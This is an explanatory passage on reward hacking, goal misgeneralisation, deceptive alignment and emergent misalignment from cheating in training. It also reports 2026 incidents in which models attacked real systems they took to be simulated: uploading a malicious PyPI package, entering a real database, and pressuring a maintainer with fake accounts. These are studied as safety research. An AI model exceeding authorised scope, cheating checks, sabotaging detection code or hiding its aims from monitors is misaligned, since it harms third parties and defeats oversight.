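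### What real tests miss

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble later use. Runs on the same day share the weather, the ground and the condition of the robot. If all 79 bicycle runs had ended without a fall, the rule would give a limit of 3.8 percent. But if falls depended entirely on the day, those runs would amount to four independent tests, and the limit would be 53 percent. *Physical AI* recommends reporting the overall average along with separate results for each group of conditions, because the separate results can reveal problems such as a policy that fails only on wet ground.

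Using the same tests to choose a policy also reintroduces the optimizer's curse. A policy that fails 10 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of passing 20 tests in a row. Among 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes all 20 tests is 93 percent. A designer who picks that policy, or retrains a policy after a failed test, needs to test it on new episodes before applying the rule.

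Finally, the rule covers only what the testers count as a failure, so an agent with a perfect record could still behave like the package-throwing humanoid.

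## Unintended behaviour that carries over from the proxy to real use

An agent can go wrong in real use for different reasons, and each needs a different fix. Suppose the can-collecting robot trained in a simulated office. If the real floor is more slippery, the robot may skid into the furniture and collect nothing. If the simulator counted a can every time the gripper closed on one, the robot may have learned to pick up and drop the same can repeatedly, and it may keep doing so in the real office. If every simulated can stood on a red table, the robot may drive skilfully between red tables and ignore the cans on the floor.

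The red-table robot is an example of goal misgeneralisation. It has kept its skills but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

| Problem | Skill in real use | Reward it was trained on | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fails | Lost | Low | More accurate or more varied dynamics |
| The agent keeps using a loophole | Kept | High, if the loophole still exists | A different reward or different rules |
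| The agent pursues another goal | Kept | Low | Training situations in which the two goals conflict |

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the last two cases by the agent's score on the training reward. An agent that exploits a badly specified reward still scores highly on it, while an agent with the wrong goal scores poorly even if the reward is correct. This distinction is less clear when a loophole exists only in the proxy. The Doom agent's trick for extinguishing fireballs would earn nothing in the real game, so one could not tell from its score there which problem it had.

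### Loopholes in the game and in the judge

Mikayel Samvelyan gave Dharna and colleagues a firsthand account of a loophole in the StarCraft II benchmark. Agents earned reward for damaging an enemy unit's health or shield. Protoss units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to leave them alive, wait for the shields to recover and attack again. The trick also works in StarCraft itself, just as circling the lagoon works in CoastRunners.

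In the other case, Samvelyan's team was searching for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A reward model estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and an evolutionary search kept the prompts with the highest estimates. Some of these prompts were so strange that they confused the reward model too. It began to classify safe answers as unsafe, so the collection filled up with prompts that did not produce unsafe answers. The team replaced the score with a judge that compares answers, which was harder to fool.

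### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in experiments. Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid monsters and obstacles, and gets its only reward, 10, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

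In the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

Training on thousands of different levels did not prevent this, because the coin was at the wall in all of them. When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. The incentive to do so was small, since an agent that ignored the coin but still bumped into it in half of those levels would lose only 1 percent of the total reward.

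*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found another easy fix. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. Agents in mazes needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, and it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

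An agent can learn a wrong goal even if that goal does not perfectly match the intended one in training. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, before opening the last chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. A proxy that misrepresents how scarce something is could teach the same kind of habit.

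None of these experiments used a learned proxy, but proxies can easily create the same coincidences. A world model trained on recordings reproduces whatever always occurred together in them, and an evolved environment need not distinguish between two goals that score equally well on the real task. Domain randomisation helps only if it varies the features that coincide. Randomising the colours and obstacles in CoinRun, for example, would not have moved the coin away from the wall.

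### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. It compares two explanations of an agent's recorded moves, one in which the agent is heading for some goal and one in which it follows an arbitrary rule that assigns a move to each situation. If the reward is low but the goal explains the moves better, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

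In a trial of this test on a small grid, every accessible square was a possible goal. One policy always went to the square where the goal had been during training. Its moves had a probability of e^−14.1 under the goal explanation and e^−30 under the arbitrary rule, so they were about eight million times more likely under the goal explanation. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The test gave only a 7 percent probability that this policy was pursuing a goal.

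The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, which is easy to write for a grid world and very hard for a language model. In practice, researchers watch the agent, guess its goal, and then design a situation that could prove the guess wrong.

In one CoinRun test, the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. An agent whose goal was the wall would have stopped there, but this one kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The agent therefore acted as if its goal was to move right, while its reward estimates fit a goal of reaching the wall, and neither goal was the coin.

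### Whether training gives an agent an objective

Researchers disagree about whether it is useful to describe such an agent as having an objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a network that searches over possible actions and picks the one that best meets an internal objective. Training selects such a network for its behaviour on the training tasks, so an internal objective that produces good behaviour there can survive even if it leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

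"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a more worrying possibility, deceptive alignment. If a network's objective extends beyond the current episode and the network can represent that it is in training, it might score well to avoid being changed. It would then act differently once it recognised that training was over. This was a theoretical argument, and Langosco and colleagues note that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

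Turner objected in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) to the common assumption that an agent trained on reward will come to want reward. In the simplest policy-gradient method, reward enters through a formula for changing the network's weights θ:

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here G is the return, α sets the size of the step, and the gradient points towards weights that make the chosen action more likely. The agent never needs to observe G. A high return strengthens whatever processing led to the action, and Turner argues that this is all reward does. Rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens its tendencies to do so, but not necessarily an interest in the reward signal.

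The formula also explains the coin example. A run that ends at the coin strengthens "go right" and "go to the coin" equally, because both lead to the same actions.

Hubinger and colleagues would also expect the CoinRun result, since both positions hold that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal. The positions differ on whether to look for one objective inside the agent or for many habits that different situations trigger. The walk through the wall fits the habits view slightly better, because the agent's choices did not match its estimates of reward. But a small network that plays a platform game may do no internal search, so its behaviour is weak evidence about systems that can plan.

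The two views predict different behaviour when the real environment contains a loophole that the proxy lacked. An agent whose objective is reward would look for the loophole and might find it. On Turner's account, the agent has no particular reason to look, because training never strengthened any behaviour that used the loophole. His account also implies that an agent that learned to exploit a loophole in the proxy can continue the habit in real use, even when it no longer produces reward.

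Hubinger and colleagues also disagree with Turner about agents that can tell the proxy from the real task. If Hubinger and colleagues are right that deceptive alignment is possible, an obviously artificial proxy would let such an agent behave well only during training. On Turner's account, the agent could also behave differently in the two settings, but only if the settings trigger different learned habits. Because both accounts allow a difference in behaviour, researchers would have to show why it occurs to settle the dispute.

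### Does more capability make it worse?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study, tested nine faulty rewards across four tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control and an Atari game. It varied the agents' network size, training time, choice of actions and quality of observations. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests on weaker agents would have given no warning of the drop. Laidlaw and colleagues later used three of these tasks to test their penalty.

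Dharna and colleagues' collection includes one such case, a 2024 system called Motif, which trained agents for the dungeon game NetHack with a reward model based on a language model's judgements of progress. On a task that required finding a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon, the agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, which nobody had achieved before. But it usually stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed appearance at random, and the task's checker recorded a success as soon as one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and Motif's researchers suspect that their system's better exploration exposed it.

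In one analysis of recent language models, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that all of them sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, but that more capable models did not consistently cheat more. The institute suggests that the details of training, including training for good conduct, matter as well as capability. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding, because they changed capability while holding the reward fixed, whereas companies change many things between one model and the next.

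### Reward hacking that spread to other behaviour

Learning to exploit a loophole may also affect unrelated behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers further trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the program exit early with a code that the checker treats as success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew to be vulnerable to these tricks.

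Around the time the model learned to cheat, its results got worse on every test of misaligned behaviour, although none of those behaviours had earned reward. The tests included questions about the model's goals, offers from people with harmful intentions and longer tasks with software tools. In about half its answers to questions about its goals, the model reasoned about hiding its real aims behind a friendly reply. In another test, which involved working on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time.

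Ordinary training on human preferences only partly fixed the misbehaviour. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations like those it was trained on, but still misbehaved in tasks where it used tools. A designer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was gone.

Three measures worked better: preventing the model from learning to cheat, using more varied situations in the preference training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating is acceptable. With this prompting, the model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

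Reward alone does not easily explain the result of inoculation prompting, since the model earned reward for the same tricks with or without the added instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that pretraining on human text links cheating with other bad conduct, and that telling the model the cheating is allowed breaks this link. On this explanation, what an agent learns from exploiting a loophole depends on whether the context presents it as cheating or as permitted. That applies to language models but hardly to a CoinRun agent, which is not pretrained on text.

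The researchers taught the model the tricks and chose environments where the tricks worked. Their study shows that the spread can happen in realistic training environments, but not how often it happens in normal training. Inoculation leaves the original loophole in place, so a designer who needs code that doesn't exploit it still has to fix the checker.

### Acting on real systems as if they were simulated

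In 2026, several models carried behaviour suited to a simulation into the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured and connected to the internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

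The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where programmers download most Python software, so that the fictional target would install it. It spent hundreds of steps trying to get an email account and a phone number, and eventually published the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of the machines leaked a password, which the model used to enter a real company's database.

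Throughout the incident, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. To check whether the evidence justified this, Anthropic showed each tool's output separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence that way in only about 1 percent of its steps. It could evidently recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

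Anthropic then replayed parts of the record with changes. Just before the model committed to the upload, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which its reasoning mentioned that possibility from about 11 to 88 percent. It still acted outside its test environment about 45 percent of the time, much as before. The only change that worked was a line in the latest output stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet. With that line, the model never continued with its original upload, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

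A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one. The model was much less likely to continue when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

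### When saying that the target was real did not help

The UK institute also had an incident in July 2026. Its testers had deliberately left internet access on, as they usually did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

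In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run from just before the model submitted the code. Long tasks overflow a model's memory, so the testing software periodically replaces the earlier steps with a summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator without internet access then generated the tools' responses for up to 50 turns.

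With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked as often as before. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred that it should stop.

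This seems to conflict with Anthropic's replay, in which one clear statement ended the original upload plan. Where each test placed its text could explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, before the model had committed to the plan, while the institute put its edits in a summary that moved further into the past with every turn. Given the momentum effect, the summary should have less influence. But the tests also used different incidents and replay lengths, and nobody has compared the two placements directly.

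Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would hurt real people. With a simpler question, whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises around the same temptation. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

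| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

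GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack was difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might succeed. Results depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30 percent of the time.

### The search for a cause in training

These incidents resemble goal misgeneralisation, but nobody has shown that training on proxies caused them. In a sealed exercise, every system the model can reach is a permitted target. A model that attacks whatever it can reach would therefore earn the same reward as one that attacks only permitted targets, just as running right earned the same reward as fetching the coin. Opus 4.7's assumption that a reachable company must be part of the exercise fits this explanation well. So does Anthropic's finding that all the models were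 still trying to complete their assigned tasks and showed no sign of other goals.

The evidence from training is less supportive. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Some reinforcement-learning runs contained the same reasoning. If the environments had rewarded it directly, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it did not. In a separate test, adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that favours finishing the task, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they had no access to the training process.

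It is also unclear whether the model sincerely mistook its environment for a simulation or adapted its reasoning to suit its plan. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when told that no operator would read them, compared with 13 percent otherwise, which suggests that the answers did not depend on the evidence alone. In either case, a monitoring program that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

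Newer Anthropic models attack less often, but they also recognise tests more often. Mythos 5 considered whether its conduct was being tested in only 2 percent of the simulated exercises, while several later models did so frequently. The later models' low attack rates could reflect better training, better recognition of tests or both. GPT-6 Astra's attacks may instead overstate what it would do on a real network, because in 89 percent of its runs its reasoning correctly stated that the tools' replies were fabricated.

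Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. Mythos 5 also described its surroundings this way in its reasoning when it was on the real internet.
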